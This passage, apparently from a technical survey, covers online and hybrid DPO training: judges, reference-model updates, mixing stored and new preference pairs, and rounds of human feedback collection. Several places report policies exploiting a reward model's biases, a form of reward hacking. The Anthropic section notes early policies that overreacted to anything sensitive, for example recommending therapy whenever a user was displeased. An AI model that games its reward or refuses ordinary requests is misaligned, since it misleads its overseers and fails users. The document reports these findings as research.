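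*How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) generates responses only four times in 4,096 updates, on five models that include the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) describes an off-policy method that equals or beats GRPO on competition mathematics and programming. But these studies mostly use tasks with checkable answers, where the judge stays correct however much the policy changes. A reward model may become less accurate as the policy changes. In Meta's chat experiments, training was too unstable to use at s = 100, where one interval covered more than three passes through the prompts.

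For DPO with a reward model, an interval of 5 to 10 updates is therefore a reasonable starting point. A developer with many prompts and a reliable checker can try an interval of 100. The interval should stay well below the number of updates in one pass through the prompts, so the generator changes before the prompts repeat.

### How many responses per prompt

Online AI feedback uses two responses per prompt. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version that samples more responses and keeps the best and worst, as Meta did for chat. Sampling more widens the gap between the chosen and rejected responses, with diminishing returns. If a judge's scores for one prompt follow a bell curve, the expected gap between best and worst is 1.1 standard deviations with two responses, 2.8 with eight and 3.5 with sixteen. Going from eight to sixteen doubles the number of responses generated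 but widens the gap by only a quarter. If the judge makes errors, some of the extra gap comes from those errors, since the highest score often goes to a response the judge overrated.

On tasks with right and wrong answers, generating more responses also raises the chance of getting at least one correct and one incorrect response, which training needs to form a pair. If a policy solves a problem 5% of the time, two responses will include both kinds 10% of the time, eight responses 34% and sixteen responses 56%. About half of the mathematics problems in each of Meta's batches produced no usable pair.

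Lanchantin and colleagues varied the group size only for GRPO. Accuracy on MATH500 was 55.7% with four responses, 58.1% with eight and 57.6% with twelve. They also tried a version of DPO that pairs every correct response with every incorrect one, which did no better than using a single random pair. Eight responses is a sensible default if there is enough compute to generate them, and there is little reason to train on every pair.

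### Which judge to use

The quality of the judge can determine whether online training is worthwhile. Guo and colleagues repeated their summarisation experiment with smaller judges, training the smallest PaLM 2 model each time. They then used Gemini Pro to compare the resulting policies with a policy trained with offline DPO on human labels.

| Judge for online DPO | Win rate against the starting model | Win rate against offline DPO |
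|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2, extra small (same size as the policy) | 82.3% | 35.8% |
| PaLM 2, small | 86.9% | 46.7% |
| PaLM 2, large | 95.2% | 82.1% |

Online DPO lost to offline DPO with either of the smaller judges, so new responses did not make up for replacing human labels with weaker ones. Human raters saw a smaller difference, scoring the policy from the smallest judge at 3.41 out of 5 and offline DPO at 3.46. The result also depends on the task. On helpfulness, a small policy trained with an extra-small judge won 59% of comparisons with offline DPO, so a judge can be weaker than the policy and still be useful.

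A prompted language model may also judge better than a reward model trained to imitate it. Guo and colleagues ran online DPO with the reward model from their AI-feedback baseline, and the resulting policy won fewer than 30% of comparisons against a policy trained on direct judgements from the large PaLM 2 model. They suspect that the reward model performed poorly on responses unlike those in its training data. They could have retrained it as the policy changed, but that would have been expensive.

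A language-model judge is also easy to redirect by changing its instructions. When Guo and colleagues asked it to prefer "helpful and very short" responses, the policy's average response length fell from about 120 tokens to about 40, and its quality score fell from 4.08 to 3.26, barely above the starting model's 3.19. Someone with a fixed dataset can use this to add a requirement that the original raters never considered, but must then rely on the judge's interpretation of the instruction instead of evidence from people.

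Judges also differ in the form of their answers. He, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Advantage Regression*, found that a language model agreed with human judgements more often when it scored responses than when it chose directly between two. *Ministral 3* (2026), Mistral's report on a family of models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, describes training a pairwise reward model that takes both responses as input and estimates the probability p that the first is better. The loss uses both possible labels, weighted by p and 1 − p.

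As in DP3O, these soft labels give each pair its own stopping point. This works only if the probabilities are accurate, so Mistral's team calibrated the reward model. They also automatically marked any response stuck in an endless loop as the loser, regardless of the reward model's output. If the policy developed this fault during training, few stored pairs would contain it.

A program that checks answers is the most reliable judge where one exists, and it can preserve skills that a reward model does not cover. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained only on chat, accuracy on MATH500 fell from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on chat and mathematics together, each with its own judge, raised it to 57.3%, and the AlpacaEval win rate was slightly higher than after chat training alone. Order matters when the two stages are separate. Training on chat and then mathematics gave 54.7% on MATH500, compared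 with 33.3% for the reverse order.

### Whether to move the reference model

A developer who refreshes the generator can also refresh the reference model, so that the next round starts from the improved policy. Kim and colleagues show that refreshing the reference model changes the training objective.

Suppose each round reaches its optimum. The first round multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r/β), where r is the judge's score, and rescales. If the resulting policy becomes the new reference and the scores stay the same, the second round multiplies by exp(r/β) again. After K rounds the policy is proportional to

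π_ref(y|x) · exp(K · r(x, y)/β),

where π_ref is the original reference model. If it writes two responses equally often and one scores β higher than the other, the odds in favour of the better one are 2.7 to 1 after one round, 20 to 1 after three and 22,000 to 1 after ten. At β = 0.1, the scores imply that only 52.5% of raters would choose the favoured response. With enough rounds, the policy nearly always writes whichever response the judge scores highest, however small its lead.

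The formula also shows that K rounds with a moving reference have the same optimum as one round with a fixed reference and β divided by K. A developer who moves the reference therefore weakens the penalty each round, and should account for this when choosing the number of rounds.

Kim and colleagues offer two remedies. The simpler one is to keep the original reference model while updating the generator. The other updates the reference too, but subtracts β log(π_k/π_ref) from the judge's scores, where π_k is the latest policy. This removes the reward that the policy has already learned, so the optimum is again the original reference multiplied once by exp(r/β). Subtracting only part of this term gives a compromise.

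The experiments tested this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with chat prompts. DPO with the original reference and new responses each round reached AlpacaEval win rates of 39.8%, 43.2% and 45.4% over three rounds, compared with 41.3% for three epochs on the first model's responses. A fixed reference therefore did not stop the policy from improving. REBEL, a method that fits differences in reward and moves its reference each round, peaked at 43.8% in the third round and fell to 42.9% by the fifth. With a partial correction, its win rate was still rising at 44.1%. The pattern fits the theory, but the differences are small, and REBEL's β also changed over the first three rounds.

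In Meta's mathematics experiments, by contrast, a fixed reference made the collapse in length more likely. Lanchantin and colleagues therefore moved the reference along with the generator in the semi-online and online DPO runs on mathematics, but kept it fixed in the chat runs. The two findings are compatible because Kim and colleagues want the policy to match raters' preferences, including their uncertainty, which makes extreme odds an error. In mathematics, a correct answer should have extreme odds over a wrong one, so compounding does less harm when the judge is a reliable checker, though it can still reduce the variety of solutions. It remains unclear why the moving reference prevented the collapse.

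At s = 1, moving the reference after every update removes the penalty. The policy and the reference are then identical whenever the loss is computed, so every margin is zero and β only scales the step. *Humanline* avoids this by copying the policy just before each update, which leaves the reference one step behind. The researchers found that making the policy and the reference identical gave worse results.

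*Humanline* also suggests that updating the reference model during training can provide some of the benefit of sampling new responses. On chat prompts, Llama-3-8B-Instruct did 1.3 to 1.6 times as well against a frontier model after online training as after offline training. The researchers closed this gap using stored responses from other models, by updating the reference model every step and limiting how much each token's probability ratio could affect the loss. Most of the gain came from updating the reference model. The method helped less when the starting model assigned low probability to the stored responses. On mathematics, updating the reference model every step made rewards collapse, but updating it every 12 to 24 steps kept training stable. With these settings, training that sampled responses 64 times less often than online GRPO reached the same accuracy, 59.3%.

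Older methods use gentler schedules for updating the reference. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (2024) describes a "soft" update, which shifts the reference's weights a small fraction of the way towards the policy's at every step, and a "hard" update, which replaces them with the policy's at intervals. Neither prevents the reference from eventually drifting too far. *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* (2025) found that image models degenerated when a hard update every 32 steps moved the reference away from the original model. The researchers solved this by freezing the reference once its distance from the original passed a limit.

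When the judge imitates human preferences, keeping the original reference model is the safer default. If a run with a checkable reward becomes unstable, it is worth trying to update the reference model while plotting KL divergence from the original model throughout. Divergence measured from the latest reference would leave out the change accumulated before that update.

### Results on newer models

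Online DPO has become part of production training recipes. The *Ministral 3* team applied it after supervised fine-tuning, with two responses per prompt, and found that it matched human preferences significantly better than offline DPO, though they give no figures. They also used it on their reasoning models after GRPO, showing the judge only the final answer. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models improved substantially on chat benchmarks. The 3-billion-parameter model hardly changed on public benchmarks but did better in internal human evaluations. The *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar stage with soft labels for a model that also reads images. *SVSR* (2026) uses semi-online DPO, with a stronger model as judge, to teach such models to check their own reasoning.

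*How to Spend Your Oracle Budget* (2026) ran a more controlled comparison on protein structure prediction. It gave online and offline DPO the same number of calls to a scoring function and measured how well the predicted structures matched the true one, on a scale from 0 to 1. With 100 calls, the two methods scored almost the same. With 1,000, online DPO averaged 0.71, while offline DPO stayed between 0.55 and 0.57 regardless of the number of calls. Because both methods had the same number of calls, extra labels can't explain online DPO's advantage. However, the test covers a single protein, and its scoring function is far more reliable than a model of human preferences.

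*CroCo* (2026), a study of preference training across languages, found the opposite. With 16 responses per prompt and the same reward model as judge, offline DPO rose to about 0.6 above the baseline by step 200 and stayed there, while online DPO fluctuated within 0.2 of the baseline. The researchers attribute this to the policy exploiting the biases of a reward model trained separately from it. That can't be the whole explanation, because Meta's reward model was also trained separately, and online DPO easily outperformed offline DPO in that study. The judge may have been less reliable in the languages that *CroCo* covers, or the online settings may have needed more tuning. Offline DPO on the starting model's own responses, with the same judge, is therefore a useful comparison for anyone adopting online DPO. It requires only one round of generation and shows whether refreshing the generator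 has helped.

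## Combining stored comparisons with new samples

Once a judge is labelling new responses, the policy usually stops training on the human comparisons. Hybrid methods keep these stored comparisons in the training data and add samples from the policy. None of the hybrids below uses new human judgements. The samples add information about the policy itself, such as how far it has drifted and which mistakes it makes now.

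### HyPO: new samples without labels

Song and colleagues' hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO) needs no judge. It computes the DPO loss on the stored pairs and uses the policy's samples only to measure the policy's KL divergence from the reference model. Each update has five steps.

1. Draw a batch of stored comparisons.
2. Compute the DPO term, the sum of log σ(margin) over the batch.
3. Take prompts from the dataset and have the current policy write responses to them. Nobody labels these responses.
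4. For each new response, compute the log-ratio log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)], treat it as a constant, and multiply it by log π(y|x). The sum of these products is the KL term.
5. Adjust the policy to increase the DPO term minus λ times the KL term, where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The gradient of the product in step 4 matches the gradient of the KL divergence on average. The product's value isn't the divergence, but training uses only the gradient. Song and colleagues drew two responses per prompt and used each as a baseline for the other. If the two responses have log-ratios of 60 and 40 nats, the update makes the first less likely and the second more likely, which moves probability towards text closer to the reference model.

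The penalty comes from the coverage theorems. Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs only local coverage if it is held to the same limit on KL divergence that bounded scores give RLHF. Since nobody knows the right limit in practice, they replace it with the penalty and tune λ.

The table shows their results. GPT-4 judged the summaries, and MT-Bench is a chat benchmark scored out of 10.

| Task and measure | Starting model | DPO | HyPO |
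|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 1.4B model, win rate | – | 42.2% | 46.4% |
| Summaries, 1.4B model, KL divergence | 0 | 44.9 nats | 27.1 nats |
| Summaries, 2.8B model, win rate | – | 44.4% | 50.5% |
| Summaries, 2.8B model, KL divergence | 0 | 69.0 nats | 49.0 nats |
| Chat, 8B model, AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled) | 26.0% | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| Chat, 8B model, MT-Bench | 8.10 | 7.75 | 8.09 |

On summaries, HyPO had a higher win rate than DPO while staying closer to the reference model, and it also drifted less when training continued for five epochs. The chat results are weaker. On MT-Bench, DPO lowered the starting model's score, while HyPO only matched it. The chat runs also gave HyPO a length penalty that DPO lacked, equivalent to 6 nats for a 300-token response, so the KL term may not account for all of the AlpacaEval gain.

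PPO still had a higher win rate than HyPO on summaries. Song and colleagues suggest that a learned reward function may generalise better than DPO's implicit reward. Later comparisons of explicit and implicit reward models support this on familiar subjects.

HyPO doesn't require training a reward model or a value network, but generating responses makes training slower. An epoch of summarisation took 4 to 5 hours, compared with 1 to 2 for DPO. In chat, where responses are longer, it took 18 hours instead of 3. Song and colleagues used the same β of 0.05 for both methods, so it's unclear how much of HyPO's benefit DPO could have gained from a larger β, which would add no training time. A larger β is worth trying first, and HyPO makes sense if the policy still drifts and there is no trustworthy judge.

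### The order of stored and new pairs

A developer who has a judge to label new pairs can train on both stored and new pairs, and must decide which to use first. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) tested all four combinations of stored and new pairs across two rounds of DPO in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization*. The stored pairs came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of responses by many models. For the new pairs, the current policy wrote two responses to each of the same prompts. A small preference model, PairRM, labelled both kinds.

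Of the three starting models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had already been through RLHF, while Zephyr-7B and Phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters) had only been through supervised fine-tuning. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Training | Llama-3 | Zephyr | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Stored | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| New | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| Stored, then stored | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
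| Stored, then new | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |
| New, then stored | 36.4% | 22.2% | 5.7% |
| New, then new | 44.5% | 19.2% | 5.6% |

Llama-3 learned more from its own responses in every round. Zephyr did best by far with stored pairs followed by new ones, and did 11 points worse with the order reversed. Phi-2 hardly improved under any schedule. With 805 test prompts, a win rate near 6% has a standard error of about 0.8 points, so the ranking of its schedules is unreliable.

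Sun and colleagues explain the pattern by dividing training into two stages. In the first, which they call preference injection, the model doesn't yet write responses that the judge would rate highly, so its samples provide little information about good responses, and varied responses from other models are more useful. In the second, preference fine-tuning, the model can already write good responses, and the quality of the training pairs matters more than their variety. On this account, Llama-3 began in the second stage, Zephyr reached it after one round of training on stored pairs, and Phi-2 never reached it.

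To check that the pattern wasn't simply due to the source of the responses, they also trained Zephyr on pairs written by Llama-3. These pairs were off-policy but of higher quality than the stored ones, and the two responses in each pair were more alike. Starting from the supervised model, training on Llama-3's pairs raised the win rate by 5.4 points, about as much as training on Zephyr's own pairs (5.6) and much less than training on the stored pairs (12.7). After a round of training on stored pairs, Llama-3's pairs added 8.6 points, while more stored pairs added only 3.0.

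This supports the idea that a model benefits from different data as training progresses, but there is weaker evidence that variety matters most early on. Sun and colleagues measure variety by the difference in log-probability between the two responses in a pair, which is closer to contrast within a pair than to the range of content across a dataset. The stored pairs may have worked better early on because of that contrast or because they covered a wider range of content.

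### A test for when to switch

Their test for choosing the next batch of data compares the policy with the models that wrote the stored responses.

1. Take a set of prompts that have two stored responses each, and have the current policy write two more.
2. For each prompt, ask the judge to compare each new response with each stored one, which gives four comparisons.
3. Train on stored pairs if the stored responses win more than half of all the comparisons, and on new pairs otherwise.

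Sun and colleagues derive this from an ideal distribution, in which a response is more probable the more the judge prefers it. They want the data source closer to this ideal, meaning the one that gives higher probability to the response the judge prefers. They cannot compute these probabilities for a dataset whose responses came from many models, so they assume that each source gives its own responses higher probability than it gives the other's. The comparison then reduces to counting how often the judge prefers each source's responses.

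They used 2,000 prompts, which required about 3.2% of the resources of a training epoch. Before training, Llama-3's responses won 62% of the comparisons, Zephyr's 40% and Phi-2's 23%. After a round of training on stored pairs, Zephyr's share rose to 66%, correctly indicating that it should switch. With two further models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B, the test picked the better source in 14 of 15 cases, although in four of these the two sources finished less than a point apart.

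The one failure came after Zephyr had trained on its own responses. PairRM preferred its new responses 58% of the time, but training on stored pairs helped more. When GPT-4 made a similar comparison with an adjustment for length, the new responses won only 46%. The test's reliability therefore depends on the judge, and a judge that adjusts for length is safer. The test also can't predict instability. When Sun and colleagues replaced DPO with SLiC-HF, another loss for ranked pairs, the test favored new pairs for a Llama-3 model, but the model's win rate then fell from 28.9% to 12.7%.

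In all these experiments, PairRM relabelled the stored pairs, so they carried no more information about people than the new pairs did. Real human labels would give the stored pairs an advantage that the experiments don't measure.

### How much the quality of each response matters

The quality of the chosen response in a stored pair matters much more than the quality of the rejected one. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) gave each prompt five responses of different quality, as scored by a large reward model, and trained an 8-billion-parameter supervised model on different combinations of them. On UltraFeedback prompts, when the rejected response was always the worst of the five, raising the chosen response from low quality to the best available increased the AlpacaEval win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%. When the chosen response was always the best, changing the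 rejected one moved the win rate only between 33.6% and 36.5%.

Widening the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses helps mainly when the chosen responses get better. Pan and colleagues raised the win rate by only 0.8 to 1.4 points when they widened the gap by replacing only the rejected responses, but by 7.1 to 8.7 points when they improved the chosen responses and kept the gap about the same.

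Their theory starts from how often each response appears as chosen and as rejected. Let π_w(y|x) be the distribution of chosen responses and π_l(y|x) the distribution of rejected ones, and assume that the two responses in a pair are independent given the prompt. The policy that minimises the DPO loss is then proportional to

π_ref(y|x) · [π_w(y|x) / π_l(y|x)]^(1/β).

If β is 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference model, the policy reproduces the chosen responses. The formula doesn't imply that the chosen responses set a ceiling on performance, although Pan and colleagues conclude that they do. Suppose a response can be good or bad, the reference model writes both equally often, and good responses make up two thirds of the chosen ones and one third of the rejected ones. At β = 1 the best policy writes good responses 80% of the time, more often than they appear among the chosen.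 At β = 0.1 it writes good responses almost every time. The practical ceiling is that the policy can't learn from the pairs a kind of response that the dataset lacks, unless it generalises to it.

### Keeping the chosen response and sampling the rejected one

An obvious hybrid pairs the response that people chose with a new one from the policy, which is labelled as rejected. Developers don't need a judge to compare the two if they are confident that the stored response is better. Pan and colleagues show that, for small β, training on these pairs is little more than supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses with a weak KL penalty.

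This is because lowering the probability of a policy's own samples has almost no effect on average. Making one sample less likely makes others more likely, and these changes cancel when the samples follow the policy's own distribution and have equal weights. Only the training towards the chosen response remains. In the experiments, this hybrid reached a win rate of 37.6% on UltraFeedback prompts, against 35.8% for supervised training on the same chosen responses. On prompts from Open Assistant 2, a smaller dataset, it reached 19.0%, against 18.7%. These differences are small, and the hybrid requires the developer to generate samples throughout training.

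The argument depends on the rejected responses coming from the current policy. In *Olmo 3*, the rejected responses came from a much smaller model, and pairing them with good responses helped, while supervised training on the good responses alone did harm. *CroCo* cites Pan and colleagues' theorem to explain why online DPO did badly, but the theorem doesn't apply to ordinary online DPO, because there the policy generates the chosen responses too.

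Adding a small share of new responses can still be worthwhile. Pan and colleagues took stored data with either good or poor chosen responses, mixed in rejected responses from the policy, and measured AlpacaEval win rates.

| Share of on-policy data | Good chosen responses | Poor chosen responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 34.5% | 25.8% |
| 10% | 39.4% | 27.7% |
| 20% | 39.2% | 27.4% |

Using 10% on-policy data gave all of the benefit, which was larger when the chosen responses were good. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, also rose by about a point, but the score on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, fell by 2 points on the dataset with good chosen responses. Pan and colleagues stopped at 20% because earlier work had found that too much on-policy data can destabilise training, so they did not test a half-and-half mixture.

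### Origin or quality?

*CroCo* appears to reach the opposite conclusion, that where the responses come from matters more than their quality. In its main recipe, the model writes 64 responses to each prompt, and a reward model scores them. The highest-scoring response becomes the chosen one, and a response that scores about two standard deviations below the average becomes the rejected one. Training the 9-billion-parameter EuroLLM on its own responses raised its average benchmark score in a language by up to 3.6 points, compared with at most 1.7 points when it was trained on responses that a 3-billion-parameter model wrote under the same recipe.

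This isn't conclusive, because the other model was also weaker, scoring 48.4 on the Danish benchmarks before training, compared with EuroLLM's 65.0. The difference is also smaller than the maximum gains suggest. When EuroLLM trained on all seven languages together, it gained an average of 0.4 points from its own responses and 0.2 from the other model's.

The experiments of Pan and colleagues and of Sun and colleagues are better evidence, and they suggest that the quality of responses matters more than which model wrote them. Raising the quality of the chosen responses helped a great deal, even though other models had written them. Zephyr learned more from other models' responses while its own were worse. Which model wrote the responses seems to matter when quality is similar. After its first round, Zephyr gained 12.5 points from its own responses and 8.6 from Llama-3's, which were probably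 at least as good. This advantage depends on the adjustment for length, since the unadjusted win rates were both about 37%.

High-quality responses aren't always enough to improve a policy. In experiments by Tang and colleagues, a small policy barely improved when trained on pairs of responses from a far better one, perhaps because the starting model was very unlikely to generate either response. A sensible rule is to use the source whose preferred responses are better, favor the policy's own samples when the two sources are close in quality, and be wary of stored responses that the starting model would almost never generate.

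### Rewriting stored responses

If a stored response's wording is unfamiliar to the policy, the policy can rewrite it. *Beyond Online Sampling* (Zhang, Feng, et al., 2025) introduced Dynamic Data Transformation (DDT), in which the current model paraphrases both responses in each stored pair, with instructions to preserve the content. The new pair keeps the old label, and DPO trains on it. In later rounds, the improved model paraphrases the dataset again.

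The method assumes that a response's probability under the policy depends mostly on its wording, while people's preferences depend mostly on content. It comes close to testing the effect of a response's origin, since it changes the wording while trying to keep the quality the same. The table compares it with DPO on the original pairs and on new samples. The chat figures are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval.

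| Model and test | Starting model | Stored pairs | Rewritten pairs | New samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 41.3% | 48.7% | 51.5% | 50.9% |
| Llama-3-8B, GSM8K | 74.4% | 73.0% | 79.0% | 79.3% |
| Mistral-7B, chat | 17.1% | 27.3% | 28.9% | 24.5% |
| Llama-3-8B, chat | 20.9% | 30.5% | 31.0% | 34.6% |

In the chat experiments, each model's stored pairs were sampled from the other model. Mistral and Llama-3 both did better with responses from Llama-3, the stronger model, than with Mistral's. Paraphrasing the stored responses added only 0.5 to 1.6 points. This is further evidence that a response's quality matters more than which model wrote it, though a model may also improve or damage a response while paraphrasing it.

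Rewriting helped more in mathematics, probably because of how the researchers built the stored pairs. The chosen solutions came from a public dataset, while the rejected ones were the model's own wrong answers. With DPO, the model could learn to tell them apart by style without learning anything about correctness. After the model rewrote both, style was much less useful for telling them apart.

DDT needs two generated responses per pair and no reward model. In mathematics, it produced data about four times faster than online sampling, which has to continue until a prompt has both a correct and an incorrect answer. But the content of the pairs stays fixed, which seems to limit later rounds. After a second round, Llama-3 reached 79.8% on GSM8K with rewritten pairs and 81.8% with new samples.

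Paraphrasing human comparisons carries another risk, because raters often judge the wording itself. In the example about tides, the rater preferred response A because response B was full of technical terms. A paraphrase of B might replace those terms with plain words and remove the reason for the label. Before using DDT on preferences about tone, clarity or length, a developer should read a sample of rewritten pairs and check that the old labels still hold.

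An alternative that takes less computation is to keep the stored text unchanged and adjust how much each pair counts. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes methods that weight each stored response by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the source that wrote it. This requires no generation, but the probability under the source is often unknown. It also gives little weight to good responses that the policy rarely generates, which may be the most useful for training.

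### One loss for stored and new pairs

Instead of training on stored and new pairs in turn, a method can combine them in a single loss. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment through Meta-Weighted Online Sampling*, do this with MetaAPO, which uses

L = w · L_stored + (1 − w) · L_new.

L_stored is the DPO loss on a stored pair, L_new is the DPO loss on a new pair for the same prompt, and w is a weight between 0 and 1. A small neural network computes w for each stored pair from only the log-probability that the policy's implicit reward assigns to the recorded preference. The network learns during training and tends to give a high weight to pairs for which the implicit reward already ranks the preferred response higher.

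The same weight determines where to sample. For each stored pair, the policy generates new responses to the prompt with probability 1 − w, and a reward model picks the best and worst. At w = 0.8, the policy samples for one in five such prompts, and when it does, the stored pair gets four fifths of the weight in the loss. A lower w means more sampling and more weight on the new pair. MetaAPO outperformed offline and online methods on three chat benchmarks while labelling 42% fewer new responses than online DPO.

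The saving is useful if generation or judging is the main expense, but the weighting may discount useful human labels. A policy may disagree with a stored label because the label is wrong or because the policy hasn't learned something that raters care about. In both cases, MetaAPO tends to reduce the label's weight and rely more on the reward model. The human comparisons that contradict the policy, including the most informative ones, then have the least direct influence. At the start of training, every pair gets the same weight, because the policy equals the reference model and every pair has the same log-probability of −0.69.

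He and colleagues avoid the reward model by using the policy's implicit reward. Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026) go further towards a common format in *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization*. They fit each response's log-probability to a target that depends on the response's reward but not its source, so stored and new responses can share one loss. They tested the method only on mathematics with automatically checked answers. Pairwise labels don't supply the reward that each response needs, so a developer with human comparisons would first have to fit a reward model. Nobody has shown that the method works well with one.

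### Choosing a mixture for a weak and a strong model

Suppose a developer has 40,000 human comparisons of responses from several models, and a reward model fitted to those comparisons. The developer first runs the switching test on 2,000 held-out prompts, which requires 4,000 new responses and 8,000 comparisons by the judge. A full round with eight new responses per prompt would require 320,000 responses, 80 times as many as the test.

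A small supervised model wins 35% of the test's comparisons, so its own responses are mostly worse than the stored ones. The developer should remove the stored pairs with poor chosen responses, then run one epoch of DPO on the rest. In about 10% of the remaining pairs, it's worth replacing the rejected response with one of the model's own responses that the judge scores below the chosen one. The developer then repeats the test. If the model now wins more than half of the comparisons, as Zephyr did after such a round, the next round should use new pairs. If its share has barely moved, as with Phi-2, new samples are unlikely to help, and the budget would be better spent on improving the chosen responses or starting from a stronger model.

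**A strong model.** A large instruction-tuned model wins 65%. Training it directly on all the stored pairs would probably help little. Llama-3, for example, improved by 3 points on stored pairs and 9 on new ones. The stored pairs are more useful for fitting the judge, which then labels new responses to the same prompts. Some stored pairs still belong in the mixture because their labels come directly from people. The developer can keep those where the judge scores the chosen response above both of the model's own. If 20% of prompts pass this test, 8,000 pairs remain.

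No experiment here establishes the best ratio of stored to new pairs for the strong model. The developer can compare a run on 40,000 new pairs with one on 32,000 new pairs and the 8,000 stored ones, using the same number of updates for both and a different judge for the evaluation. If the fitted reward model is too inaccurate to label the strong model's responses, rewriting the stored pairs is better when the labels concern content, and HyPO is better when they concern style.

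## Collecting new human feedback during training

A model trained on old human comparisons can label any number of new responses, but only people can show where its labels are wrong. New human feedback can also cover kinds of response that the original raters never saw, and capture any changes in people's preferences since the first labels were collected.

In the earlier example, raters had compared responses A and B but never C. Suppose the judge overrates C, and training against it yields a policy that writes C half the time. Half of the pairs sampled from this policy then compare C with A or B. If raters choose C over A in only a third of 100 such pairs, the standard error is about 5 points, which is small enough to reject the judge's prediction that C would win nearly every time. Because the policy writes C so often, its samples now commonly include the missing comparison, and a small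 batch of labels can correct the error.

### A round of collection

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected labels in rounds. The procedure has five steps when a test set is added.

1. Train the best policy that the current labels allow.
2. Let raters converse with it, showing them two responses at each turn and recording which they prefer.
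3. Set aside some of the new comparisons for testing.
4. Refit the reward model on the old and new comparisons together.
5. Train a new policy against the refitted reward model and return to step 2.

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic trained a new policy in each round instead of continuing to train the previous one. This is a sensible precaution because a policy that has learned to exploit a faulty reward model may keep behaving the same way after the reward model improves. They also deployed several versions of the policy at once to keep the responses varied.

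Someone who trains with DPO can skip the reward model and train on the pooled comparisons directly.

### Anthropic's weekly updates

Anthropic collected its helpfulness comparisons in three stages, using models with 52 billion parameters. The first 44,000 were between responses from the initial model. For the next 52,000, an early reward model picked the responses, usually the best of 16. The last 22,000 used responses from RLHF policies that the team updated roughly weekly for about five weeks.

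Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on all three sets to one trained on the first two. But the preferred policy also had about 20% more data and better training settings, so Bai and colleagues ran a controlled comparison. They trained one policy on the 44,000 initial comparisons and another on a mixture of the same size, with about 15,000 from each stage. All other settings were the same, and crowdworkers again preferred the one trained on the mixture.

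This is good evidence that newer comparisons can be more useful than the same number of old ones. It doesn't isolate the effect of the weekly updates, because a third of the mixture came from best-of-16 sampling, which doesn't require retraining the policy. The raters also changed during the project, and Bai and colleagues think their quality probably improved, so later labels may have been better regardless of which model wrote the responses.

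Later comparisons were also harder to predict. The final reward model agreed with raters on 74% of held-out comparisons from the first stage, 70% from the second and 67% from the third. As responses improve, the differences between them become subtler.

New labels help only if raters are asked the right question. To collect data on harmlessness, Anthropic asked crowdworkers to provoke the model and choose the more harmful response. These comparisons showed what to avoid but contained few examples of a thoughtful reply to a harmful request. Some early policies then gave exaggerated responses to anything sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. The team reduced the problem by training on more helpfulness prompts, and planned to ask future raters to choose the best response.

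### Llama 2's annotation batches

Meta used the same approach on a larger scale. *Llama 2* (2023), its report on a family of open models, describes 1.4 million comparisons collected in weekly batches and five successive RLHF versions of the chat model. According to the report, a reward model can quickly lose accuracy when the policy produces responses unlike those the reward model was trained on, so Meta collected comparisons of the latest model's responses before each new round of tuning.

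The team held out 1,000 comparisons from each batch as a test set. Both the previous and the new model wrote responses for the next batch, so the team could tell, without extra labelling, whether raters preferred the new version.

Reward-model accuracy was still rising when collection ended. But each batch made the dataset both larger and newer, so the effects of size and recency can't be separated here as they can in Anthropic's equal-sized comparison. Meta also checked its scores against a second reward model trained on public datasets and found no sign of divergence. The team suggested that the repeated updates might have prevented divergence, but did not test this.

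When the third version learned only from responses sampled from the second, it became worse at writing rhyming poems. The team fixed this by adding the best responses from all earlier versions to the training set. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of continual learning, describes a general form of this remedy, in which the loss rewards agreement with current preferences and penalises departures from behaviour approved in earlier rounds.

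### Asking for reasons as well as choices

An experiment by Ye and Benton (2026) suggests that each round could need far fewer labels if raters explain their judgements. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, they trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories. Claude Opus 4.1 stood in for a human expert and gave each story a written assessment and a score. A second copy of Qwen3-8B judged the stories during training.

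Ye and Benton compared each method's improvement with the improvement from training directly on the expert's scores, which took on the order of 100,000 assessments. Training against the unmodified judge achieved 8% of that improvement. The share rose to about 80% when they fine-tuned the judge on 3,000 of the expert's written assessments before training, then on 1,500 new ones every 500 training steps. They achieved the full improvement by starting with 20,000 assessments and adding 10,000 every 800 steps.

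They also trained a judge on the same number of scores without the written assessments. Each update restored its agreement with the expert, but the policy was exploiting the judge again within 200 steps. Changing only the judge's instructions was also less effective, achieving at most 35% of the improvement, with little gain after the first update.

These results favour asking raters for a sentence or two of explanation, but long critiques cost more to collect from people than from a language model. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice. They also found that over-optimisation was hard to reverse, which supports Anthropic's practice of training a new policy each round.

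### Feedback from people using a product

A deployed product can collect feedback without paying raters. The programming tool Cursor uses such feedback to train two models. One suggests code as the user types (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*), and the other is an agent that edits code on request (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, *Improving Composer through real-time RL*). At Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues trained a chatbot on the heart emoji that users can attach to a message (*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, 2025).

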